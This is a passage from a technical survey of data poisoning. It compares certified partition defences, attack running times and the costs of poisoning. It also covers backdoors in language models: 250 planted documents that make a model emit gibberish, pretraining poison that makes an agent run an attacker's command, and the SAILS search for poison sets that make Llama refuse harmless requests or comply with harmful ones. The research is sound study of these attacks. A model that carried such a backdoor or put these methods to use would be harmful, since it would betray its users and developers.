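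The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much more serious. With 50 parts, the ensemble's accuracy on clean data is 70%, whereas the metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues left an undefended network at 78%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but this defence could easily do more harm than the attack. The nine certified changes are also far fewer than the 1,050 points in TGDA's 3% budget.

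Most of the accuracy loss comes from training each model on so little data. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attacks that change only labels, in which all the models share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, it had 89.02% accuracy and a median guarantee against 392 changed labels. The guarantee holds only if the images are clean, so it doesn't cover TGDA or Gradient Canceling, which both alter images.

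### Gradient Canceling against 1,200 and 3,000 parts

Lu and colleagues (2023) tested DPA on MNIST against Gradient Canceling, which builds poison for a chosen set of parameters. They used a budget of 0.8%, close to the median guarantee, and base classifiers of the same type as the model under attack. DPA reduced the accuracy lost to poisoning by 40% to 49%. On the convolutional network, for example, the accuracy loss fell from 2.77 points to 1.66 with 1,200 parts and to 1.52 with 3,000.

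The next table subtracts each reported loss from the clean accuracy of the same system, to give the accuracy a developer would actually get.

| Model | Parts | Clean, one model | Clean, DPA | Poisoned, one model | Poisoned, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 92.35% | 89.97% | 84.10% | 85.76% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1,200 | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
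| Multilayer perceptron | 3,000 | 98.04% | 92.37% | 95.79% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional network | 1,200 | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |
| Convolutional network | 3,000 | 99.13% | 93.15% | 96.36% | 91.63% |

Under attack, logistic regression was more accurate with DPA, but both neural networks were more accurate without it, because the defence lowered their accuracy more than the attack did. Increasing the number of parts from 1,200 to 3,000 slightly reduced the damage from poisoning but lowered accuracy overall.

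The guarantee was also very pessimistic, covering only 46% to 50% of test images when every poisoned ensemble classified at least 85% correctly. One reason is that it assumes the attacker can choose different poisoned points for each test image, but an indiscriminate attack must use the same points for all of them. Lu and colleagues also made the poison for a single model trained on all the data, so an attack designed to defeat the vote might do more damage.

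### Later partition defences

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several base classifiers, which also requires more training.

Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, it can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned points in a training set of $N$ examples. If the conjecture is true and DPA's base classifiers learn from as few examples as possible, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

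DPA assumes that one poisoned point is enough to control a base classifier's vote. For attacks that change labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information about each base classifier to calculate how well it withstands changed labels. When the base classifiers were robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many small ones. So far the exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide networks.

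Researchers have also extended partition defences from images to graphs, where the examples are connected, so one change could affect several parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) therefore divides the edges and labels that an attacker might change so that each belongs to exactly one part.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the idea to OLMo-1B, a small language model, with 20 models that vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). The attack altered 10% of the preference data (records of which answers people prefer) to make the model favour content about a chosen subject. Compared with a single model, the ensemble cut the attack success rate from 24.3% to 1.56% for "Starbucks" and from 35.7% to 1.49% for "Trump". With 10% of the data altered, every part probably contained some poison,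 so the improvement goes well beyond what can be guaranteed by counting the models trained only on clean data.

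## Measuring and comparing running times

In 2022 Lu and colleagues timed TGDA against four other indiscriminate attacks on MNIST and reported that it "runs at least an order of magnitude faster" than earlier attacks. On neural networks, it was that much faster than only one of the four. The measured times also depend on the hardware, the code, the size of the training set and the work that each measurement leaves out. The same difficulties affect more recent comparisons.

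### The MNIST timings

Besides label switching and the back-gradient attack, the comparison includes two attacks designed for simpler models. Min-max avoids the metagradient by raising the training loss instead of the validation loss. Improved min-max also requires the poisoned points to have a low loss under a chosen set of bad parameters, which the attacker usually gets by training a model on data with many switched labels. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost at a 3% budget, with the crafting time in brackets.

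| Attack | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label switching | 1.52 (0 h) | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.01 (0 h) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

Back-gradient took 16 to 29 times as long as TGDA, so the claim holds for back-gradient on all three models. Improved min-max took 17 times as long as TGDA on logistic regression, but only five times as long on the perceptron and three times on the convolutional network. Min-max was faster than TGDA on every model. On logistic regression it did 91% as much damage as TGDA in 64% of the time, but it did not harm the two networks, whose accuracy rose slightly.

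Improved min-max and TGDA on logistic regression are the easiest pair to compare. Both lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, so their running times, 19 hours and 1.1 hours, differ only in how fast they achieved the same result. On the convolutional network, the four older attacks lowered accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point, so their running times there are the time an attacker would spend on an attack that fails.

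Label switching is a useful baseline because it takes no time. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 1.52 points. Back-gradient optimization took 27 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.01 points more than label switching did, while TGDA took 1.1 hours and lowered it by 1.27 points more.

### Hours per poisoned point

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network took nearly 90 days. It makes one poisoned point at a time, so dividing the total time by the number of points gives the average time per point. Lu and colleagues used 42,000 training images, so a 3% budget is 1,260 points. However, they ran the older attacks from existing code, which may not have set aside 18,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images for validation. If it didn't, the budget would be 1,800 points. The next table uses both counts.

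| Model | Total | Per point, 1,260 points | Per point, 1,800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 h | 77 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 239 h | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Convolutional network | 2,153 h | 1 hour 43 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

The smaller number of points is the better reading because it follows from the paper's own definitions. With either number, each point for the convolutional network took more than an hour.

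Dividing the total running time by the number of points is misleading for TGDA. The result is 3.6 minutes per point on the convolutional network, but TGDA updates all its points together, so an attacker who wanted only ten points would still need most of the 75 hours.

### What small training sets hide

The original back-gradient experiments used 1,000 training images, so they would not have suggested a running time of 90 days. By the earlier estimate, the attack needs 1,764 times less computation on 1,000 images than on 42,000, so attacking the convolutional network would take about 73 minutes instead of 2,153 hours. Attacking all three models would take less than an hour and a half in total.

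Other early experiments also used small or simplified datasets. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the attack on support vector machines used 100 training images, another attack used about 13,000 images of only two digits, and a third used 1,800 images of dogs and fish. The budgets, mostly between 3% and 30%, don't show that one attack made three poisoned points and another nearly two thousand.

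Small datasets also make attacks look stronger, as Lu and colleagues found with classifiers that distinguish 1s from 7s. In the original back-gradient paper, a 6% budget on 1,000 images nearly doubled the error rate of logistic regression. On full MNIST, with 42,000 images, a 3% budget raised it by a third, from 7.65% to 10.18%, although the smaller budget accounts for part of the difference.

A likely reason is that a small training set leaves the loss nearly flat in many directions. The inverse-Hessian formula implies that the same push from the poison moves the parameters furthest in those directions. More clean data adds curvature, so the parameters move less, even when the attacker increases the poison in proportion.

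Because a larger dataset can make an attack both slower and less effective, a test on 1,000 images can suggest that the attack takes an hour and works well when, on the full dataset, it takes three months and does almost nothing. Timings at two dataset sizes would show how fast the running time grows, which a single timing cannot show.

### The CIFAR-10 timings

Lu and colleagues left the back-gradient attack out of their CIFAR-10 tests because it took too much computation. They compared TGDA with MetaPoison and, in an appendix, with error-minimizing noise, a method for making unlearnable examples.

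| Attack | Convolutional network: points lost | Time | ResNet-18: points lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label switching | 0.45 | 0 h | 0.16 | 0 h |
| Error-minimizing noise | 0.44 | 2.2 h | 0.19 | 8.4 h |
| MetaPoison | 1.13 | 35 h | 2.05 | 108 h |
| TGDA | 4.29 | 42 h | 5.54 | 162 h |

Here TGDA was both the slowest and the most damaging attack. The accuracy drop of 1.13 points given for MetaPoison may be a misprint, because the accuracies beside it, 69.44% and 68.14%, differ by 1.30 points. Using 1.30 instead would not change the order of the attacks.

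Neither competitor was designed for this task. MetaPoison is a targeted attack, and Lu and colleagues kept its original settings, including 60 updates of the poison. Even targeted poison kept improving for up to 200 updates, and an indiscriminate attack might need more. For error-minimizing noise, Lu and colleagues apparently altered the whole training set and then used only 3% of the images, so most of the 8.4 hours was spent altering images they didn't use. These results show that both methods make poor indiscriminate attacks without adaptation, but they are weak evidence of how efficient either method is at its own task.

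### What else changes the hours

The experiments ran on a cluster with two kinds of graphics card, the Nvidia T4 and P100, and Lu and colleagues do not say which attack used which. By Nvidia's specifications, the two cards do arithmetic at similar speeds, but the P100 reads its memory about twice as fast. If TGDA ran on cards twice as fast as those used for the older attacks, then on equal hardware it would be 8 to 14 times faster than back-gradient, and 1.6 rather than 3.3 times faster than improved min-max on the convolutional network. If TGDA instead ran on cards half as fast, it could be faster than min-max on that network, where TGDA took 75 hours and min-max took 63.

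Code affects running times at least as much. TGDA and MetaPoison shared one framework, but the attacks that make one poisoned point at a time did not fit into it, so Lu and colleagues ran those attacks' existing code. Some of back-gradient's 2,153 hours may therefore be due to slow research software from 2017.

More than one group has timed TGDA and MetaPoison, which gives a rough idea of how much hardware and code matter. When Liao and colleagues ran TGDA as a baseline for their KFAC method, it did almost the same damage on MNIST as in the original paper but took 0.7 hours instead of 1.1 on logistic regression and 7.3 instead of 15 on the perceptron. MetaPoison took longer when another group ran it. Huang and colleagues reported six GPU-hours for 60 updates with a six-layer network, while the version above took 35 hours with fewer layers and less clean data. Timings of nominally the same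 attack thus differed by a factor of about two for TGDA and six for MetaPoison. A threefold lead measured by one group on unspecified GPUs is therefore weak evidence that one method is faster, but a lead of 16 to 29 times is much harder to attribute to hardware or code.

Lu and colleagues also excluded pretraining from their running times, on the grounds that it takes the same time for every method. This is true of pretraining the classifier, but TGDA also pretrains a generator, which the back-gradient attack does not have. The omission favours TGDA, though probably not by much, since pretraining the generator needs no second derivatives.

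In other cases, preparation takes most of the time. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) presents a method for making unlearnable examples and reports that a typical CIFAR-10 experiment takes about six hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, or 24 GPU-hours, including training the surrogate. Using a pretrained surrogate and one random restart cuts this by a factor of about eight, to three GPU-hours. Both figures are accurate, so a rival method could look eight times better or worse depending on which one its designers quote.

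The accuracy figures for TGDA are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.07 points on MNIST, while the older attacks have a single figure each. Back-gradient and improved min-max are too close to rank on the convolutional network, at 0.09 and 0.06 points, particularly as the values calculated from the printed accuracies are 0.11 and 0.08. Both network figures for min-max, −0.03 and −0.42, are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the version of TGDA in which both sides use the same loss. The same runs may have supplied both tables, in which case it is unclear which code took the 13 and 63 hours.

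### A trigger that needs no optimization

Some backdoor attacks take almost no time to prepare. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derive a clean-label trigger from a formula, without training a surrogate or looking at any data. The trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker:

$$x'_{u,v} = x_{u,v} + \alpha\,(-1)^{u+v}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the pixel's row and column, and $\alpha$ is the size of the change, which is the same in all three colour channels. The attacker clips the result to valid pixel values, adds the pattern to a few training images of the target class, and later adds it to any image they want the model to misclassify.

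The derivation starts from the idea that a model will learn a trigger easily if it stands out from the ordinary variation between images. For a pattern $\delta$, the measure of this is $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images. A pattern scores highly if it points in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang, Huang and colleagues replace its inverse with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. For a pattern $g$ with values between −1 and 1, the score becomes

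$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ positive. Each term in the first sum is largest when two neighbours take opposite extreme values, and each term in the second when a pixel takes either extreme. Only a checkerboard does both everywhere at once. The solution does not depend on $\lambda$ or $\beta$, so there is nothing to tune.

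Yang, Huang and colleagues describe their timing more fully than most. They averaged five runs on one RTX 4090 card and counted surrogate training and all other work specific to the attack, but not victim training. Checkerboard took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset. Most of the optimized attacks took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (17 minutes to 28 hours), and three took 100,000 seconds or more on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They note that the time for one baseline, BAAT, excludes pretraining the generative model it uses to edit images, and they warn against comparing that time directly with the others.

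The next table lists generation times and success rates on CIFAR-10. It includes SIG, an older attack that adds a fixed wave pattern. In the column for 20 images, every attack except BAAT had to keep its changes to pixel values within 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. In the column for 500 images, each baseline used its own published settings, and Checkerboard used a limit of 16.

| Attack | Generation time | Success, 20 images | Success, 500 images |
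|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Under 0.1 s | 95.72% | 100% |
| SIG | Under 0.1 s | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| GenBound | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 s | 10.18% | 93.1% |
| COMBAT | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 s | 6.08% | 92.18% |
| Narcissus | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 s | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 s | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| BAAT | Pretraining left out | 34.99% | 95.12% |

With 20 images, the optimized attacks were working far below the budgets they were designed for, as MetaPoison was in the indiscriminate comparison. The 500-image column is fairer to them, and it shows SIG doing about as well as the best optimized attacks that limit pixel changes. Hours of optimization therefore gave little advantage in that setting, although the published settings allow different amounts of visible change. Attacks re-run as baselines may also do worse than they originally did. Sleeper Agent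 reached 61.3% here, but 85.3% in the experiments of Souri and colleagues, which altered the same number of images and retrained the surrogate four times.

With 20 images, Checkerboard's success rate fell to 35.77% on a small vision transformer trained from scratch, and on the ImageNet subset it required altering 40% of the target class. Its formula also applies only to backdoor attacks, because an indiscriminate attacker doesn't alter inputs after training. No comparable formula exists for indiscriminate attacks.

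Optimized triggers need not take hours either. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) timed several on one A100 GPU, and their running time grew in proportion to the number of poisoned images but stayed within minutes. Linear growth made the back-gradient attack prohibitively slow because each point took up to 1.75 hours, but it matters little when a point takes a fraction of a second.

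### When the clock covers different work

*DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) reports much closer running times. Its density-aware attack trains a generator that gives each image its own faint trigger and pushes the altered images into regions where clean data is sparse, which makes it harder for a defender to overwrite the backdoor with clean examples. Generating the triggers for CIFAR-10 took 162 minutes, compared with 152 minutes for LIRA, an earlier attack that also learns its trigger.

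The attack solves a bilevel problem whose inner half trains a network to estimate how much more common an image is among clean data than among triggered data. In each of 150 cycles, this estimator takes 400 training steps, and the generator then takes 30 steps along a metagradient calculated with the inverse-Hessian formula. Each generator step uses 20 to 40 iterations of conjugate gradient, for a total of 90,000 to 180,000 Hessian-vector products. The whole attack takes under three hours because the attacker never retrains a classifier inside the loop.

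The ten-minute difference from LIRA is too small to interpret. LIRA trains its trigger and the backdoored model together, so its 152 minutes may include a finished model. The density-aware attack produces only a trigger generator in its 162 minutes, and the victim must then train for 200 epochs. Wang and colleagues describe the 162 minutes as the time for the 150 cycles, which suggests that it excludes the time for the clean classifier and the network used to initialize the generator. They do not name the hardware or say how much the times varied between runs.

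The density-aware attack took 162 minutes, and its advantage over BadNets appeared only when the victim model was defended. Without a defence, it succeeded on essentially every triggered CIFAR-10 image at a 5% budget, but so did BadNets, which stamps on a fixed patch in under a minute. After a defender fine-tuned the victim on a small clean dataset, using the strongest of three methods, the success rate was 87.8% for the density-aware attack, 13.8% for WaveAttack, which took 98 minutes, and 5.3% for BadNets.

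### The cost of checking that an attack works

Researchers often use more computation to train victim models than to craft the poison. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), which plants backdoors by changing only labels, itemizes the computation for a whole study. It used about 3,490 victim models at 40 minutes each, 160 sets of poisoned labels at 40 minutes each, and 955 surrogate models at ten minutes each. The total was about 2,595 GPU-hours, 90% of it for the victim models. A single attack needs one surrogate and one set of labels, which take 50 minutes, so using the study's total to estimate an attacker's computation would give a figure about 3,000 times too high.

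Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained even more victims, 72,000 in total. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 50 easiest and 50 hardest to poison in each of the ten classes. For each image, they made nine poisoned datasets, one for each wrong label they wanted the victim to predict. They then trained eight victims on each of the 9,000 datasets, starting from different random parameters.

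Training victim models to verify the attack again takes most of the time. By the epoch counts given earlier for gradient matching, training the surrogate and crafting the poison together take perhaps 100 epochs at a 1% budget, while training eight victims for 40 epochs each takes 320, about three-quarters of the total. Xu and colleagues report times of up to one hour and 40 minutes for these experiments on any of three types of GPU. If that covers one poisoned dataset and its eight victims, as seems likely, the 9,000 datasets took up to 15,000 GPU-hours. When the victim retrained only its last layer, on 2,500 images, an attack took about a minute.

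Testing on fewer victims makes the measured success rate less reliable. With eight victims, its standard error can be as high as 18 percentage points. The choice of target also affects the result. Gradient matching on 100 target images of planes succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight victims and 17% worked on fewer than 40% of them. Two groups testing the same attack on different random targets could therefore report different success rates.

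Xu and colleagues propose predicting which targets are hard without running attacks. Their main measure is how often a model classifies the target image correctly during clean training, averaged over every epoch and many training runs. Images that models get right early and consistently are hard to poison. For planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the hardest images and 94% on the easiest. The measurement took 100 clean runs of 40 epochs, about as much computation as crafting and verifying ten poisoned datasets, and it ranks all 10,000 test images. A second measure is the size of the single gradient step that would make a clean model give a particular wrong label. Computing it for all nine wrong labels of one image takes 1.3 seconds.

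Such predictions can help researchers choose comparable targets, but researchers still need to verify them. The first measure failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the images predicted to be easiest to poison were in some cases the hardest.

Researchers also leave some slow attacks out of their comparisons. Xu and colleagues excluded the convex polytope attack, which uses several feature extractors at once to make poison, because one instance took more than an hour on an RTX 4090. The two attacks they tested in the same setting took 100 and 40 seconds. Such comparisons mostly cover methods fast enough to run thousands of times, but an attacker with one valuable target would not need that speed.

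### A fair comparison

To compare the speed of two attacks, researchers should run both on the same victim and dataset, with the same number of poisoned points, and measure the damage on several victims retrained from scratch. They should report GPU-hours and the type of card, with separate figures for preparation that an attacker can reuse, such as training a surrogate, for work that every new attack repeats, and for time spent trying out settings. They can then compare the time each attack takes to reach the same damage, as with the two attacks that each did 2.79 points of damage to logistic regression. This is more useful than dividing damage by hours, because label switching takes no time and would always score highest.

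The comparison of TGDA and MetaPoison on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 looks different when laid out this way.

| | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| Published time | 108 h | 162 h |
| Graphics cards | Not stated | 8 |
| GPU-hours | 108 with one card, 864 with eight | Up to 1,296 |
| Poisoned points | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Accuracy lost, three runs | 2.05 ± 0.07 points | 5.54 ± 0.03 points |
| Designed for indiscriminate attacks | No | Yes |

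TGDA did 2.7 times as much damage as MetaPoison and took 1.5 times as long, according to the published hours. TGDA ran on eight GPUs, so it used 1.5 times as many GPU-hours if MetaPoison also ran on eight, but 12 times as many if MetaPoison ran on one.

The amount of work suggests that MetaPoison ran on one card. Its settings imply about 8,640 training epochs, and 108 hours on a single card would allow 45 seconds for each, a plausible speed for a ResNet-18 on a T4 or P100. With eight cards, each epoch would have taken six minutes of GPU time, which is implausibly slow. TGDA therefore probably needed about 12 times as much computation as MetaPoison for its 2.7 times greater damage. Nobody has tested how much damage MetaPoison could do with 1,296 GPU-hours and an objective designed for the task.

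## Does the cost of computing limit attackers?

Attacking a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with TGDA took up to 1,296 GPU-hours. Figures in *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) imply a price of $1 to $2 an hour for an H200, a much faster card than those TGDA ran on. Even at that rate, the attack would cost no more than about $2,600. The back-gradient attack on MNIST took 2,153 hours, which would cost up to about $4,300, but the attacker would also have to wait 90 days.

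Many attackers face harder problems than paying for computation. They have to get access to the training data, insert enough poisoned points, and predict how an unfamiliar victim model will respond. More computation can partly make up for a small poisoning budget or an unknown victim, but it can't provide access to the data. It also can't move the model to a chosen set of parameters if the poisoning budget is below the reachability threshold.

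### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

Some attacks need no optimization. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, which all had 600 million or two billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

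Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model. The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning also hardly changed when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

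Producing such documents takes almost no computation, but optimizing them could take a great deal. Training the 13-billion-parameter model takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. This would take roughly 14,000 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. If computing an exact metagradient takes as much computation as six training runs, it would take 84,000 GPU-hours. An attacker could use a smaller surrogate model, but a backdoor this simple doesn't require one.

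The result covers simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and today's largest models are far larger. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour and whether it survived later training. Their backdoor made an agent, a model that acts by running commands, run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set without using gradients or assuming knowledge of the victim's architecture. In a four-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived clean post-training. It worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, but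 on only 10.5% with another.

That 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In otherwise matching runs with the less effective trigger, the success rate was 1.4% with 2,500 documents and 20.0% with the full 0.1%. These are single runs, but they suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for this behaviour. Success rose with model size. However, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow.

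### The price of placing data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each image dataset they studied for no more than about $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would cover at least 0.05%. The attacker would control the images but not their captions.

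Some attacks need to poison only a tiny fraction of a dataset. In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered copy. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

These prices date from 2023 and apply to public datasets with a particular weakness. Six of the datasets have since adopted integrity checks, which confirm that each downloaded image is the one originally collected. The prices do not indicate how much it would cost to reach a company's private data.

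Getting text into a language model's training data is less certain. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to place text on a web page puts it into the final training set. They multiplied the probabilities of three steps:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker's success rate depends on the share of pages on which an outsider could place text, the chance that the text survives extraction from the page, and the chance that it passes the developer's filters. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million attempts, which they consider feasible with automation. However, the 500,000 documents in the agent experiment would take about 385 million attempts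 at the same rate. For behaviours that are harder to implant, access may be a much bigger obstacle than computation.

Poisoned text may not have a lasting effect even if it enters the training data. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In contrast, larger models retained the agent backdoor better. Clean fine-tuning may overwrite a general preference more easily than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

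*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that poisoning research has not justified its assumption that attackers can alter training data, which developers usually guard for legal and safety reasons. This objection is strongest for private fine-tuning data and weaker for data collected from the public web, where researchers have now estimated what attackers would need to gain access.

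### When the victim is unknown

Knowledge of the victim matters most for attacks that depend on small, carefully optimized changes. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and training procedure because targeted attacks made on surrogate models perform far worse. Extra computation can recover some of this loss, as it did in the Sleeper Agent experiments, which used ensembles of surrogates.

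Other practical conditions can weaken an attack, no matter how much computation the attacker uses. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) tested backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Under realistic conditions, the backdoors remained a threat but were less stable and more selective than in idealized tests, and the model lost some of its ordinary usefulness.

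### Learning which examples to use

An attacker who can add only a few examples can use computation to choose them well. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five poisoned ones, chosen from a pool of 800 or 900. Across their experiments, with everything else held fixed, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were chosen. Testing every combination would take too much computation, since there are about 27 billion ways to choose four examples from 900 and each test requires fine-tuning the model.

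The SAILS method trains a small language model to predict how well a set of examples will work from the set's text. It starts by testing 500 random sets. It then predicts the results for another 500,000, tests ten, mostly those with the best predicted results, and retrains the predictor on the outcomes. This repeats until the search has used 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The table compares success rates when every method has 1,500 runs.

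| Method | Refusing harmless requests | Giving a fixed command | Agreeing to harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Random sets, best found | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Gradient-based ranking | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Gradient-based ranking did no better on average than trying random sets and keeping the best. It scores each example separately and adds up the scores, so it misses effects that depend on the combination of examples. On the first task, four copies of the best single example had no effect, while a well-chosen set of four succeeded 76% of the time. The comparison did not include exact metagradients through training.

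Each test took about three minutes on an H200, so the whole search took about 76 GPU-hours, or $75 to $150. On a larger version of the benchmark, each test took 40 minutes, and 1,500 of them would have taken 1,000 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues avoided this by training the predictor on the small version and testing only ten sets on the large one. The chosen sets succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 52% for a random search that used the same total computation.

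The search also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a commercial fine-tuning service. After 200 runs with two poisoned examples each, SAILS reached 72%, while the best of 200 random sets reached 46%. This test covered only fine-tuning.

These experiments probably overstate how much an attacker with a larger budget would gain from choosing which poisoned examples to use. Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest number of poisoned examples that had a noticeable effect, and the choice matters most at that number. An attacker who can add more examples may not need to search for the best ones. In one test, doubling the clean data reduced the selected sets' success rate to zero when each training step used all the data, although some runs with ordinary small batches still reached 71%. When the sets chosen for Llama were used on nine other models, they beat the best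 of ten random sets on six models for two of the tasks and on four models for the third.

### An attacker's costs and a researcher's

The experiments reported in *Pick Your Poison* took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours in total, 66 to 105 times as many as one search on a small benchmark. Unreported exploratory work roughly doubled that total. Researchers have to test several tasks and models, run competing methods and repeat experiments to measure success reliably, whereas an attacker needs only one set of examples that works.

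The gap is even wider for attacks that don't use optimization. Souly and colleagues had to train 72 models to find out how many documents were needed, but an attacker who relies on their result doesn't need to train any, because the target model's developer pays for the training run that installs the backdoor. Using published methods also saves attackers money, since anyone who develops a new attack must also pay for the versions that fail.

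Besides the cost of computing, attackers face obstacles that researchers can avoid. Researchers can add poison to their own copy of a dataset, as Carlini and colleagues did, while an attacker must place it in someone else's and avoid detection. An attacker may also get no feedback on whether the poison works. The SAILS search uses the success rate after every fine-tuning run, so it only works if the attacker can train the victim or a good surrogate hundreds of times. Its cost of $75 to $150 covers choosing the examples but not the rest of the attack.

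### Worst-case tests or practical threats?

Some researchers doubt that real attackers use gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the view of Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point and argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. Both papers concern attackers who disguise network traffic to get past a trained detector, but the reasoning also applies to data poisoning, because an attacker who can plant a backdoor with 250 ordinary documents has little reason to compute metagradients.

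On this view, expensive attacks are useful mainly for testing defences. A defence that withstands randomly chosen poison examples may fail against the same number of better-chosen ones, as the SAILS results suggest. Xu and colleagues apply the same worst-case reasoning to attacks. They think researchers should judge attacks on the targets that are hardest to poison, because average success rates don't show how often attacks fail on those targets.

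The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of their own attack and found none, but they did not look for other kinds. A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer might never notice it.

The argument for treating optimized attacks as practical threats is that they are improving quickly. Metagradient descent, for example, did far more damage to a CIFAR-10 network than the strongest earlier indiscriminate attack. Muhamed and colleagues consider their search well within reach of a moderately resourced attacker, and expect it to become more accessible as fine-tuning gets cheaper. However, cheaper computation does not give attackers easier access to training data, and the metagradient result assumed detailed knowledge of the victim.

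The two positions are compatible if they apply to different goals. Optimization adds little to a simple backdoor when the attacker can place a few hundred documents in the training data. It matters much more when the attacker can place only a few examples, or has a goal that no simple method achieves.

### Goals that still seem to need optimization

The amount of computation limits attackers most clearly when they want to cause a large general loss of accuracy. Switching labels barely affected a ResNet-18, and the attacks that did substantially more damage all optimized their poison. The strongest method with valid images also requires training the surrogate repeatedly.

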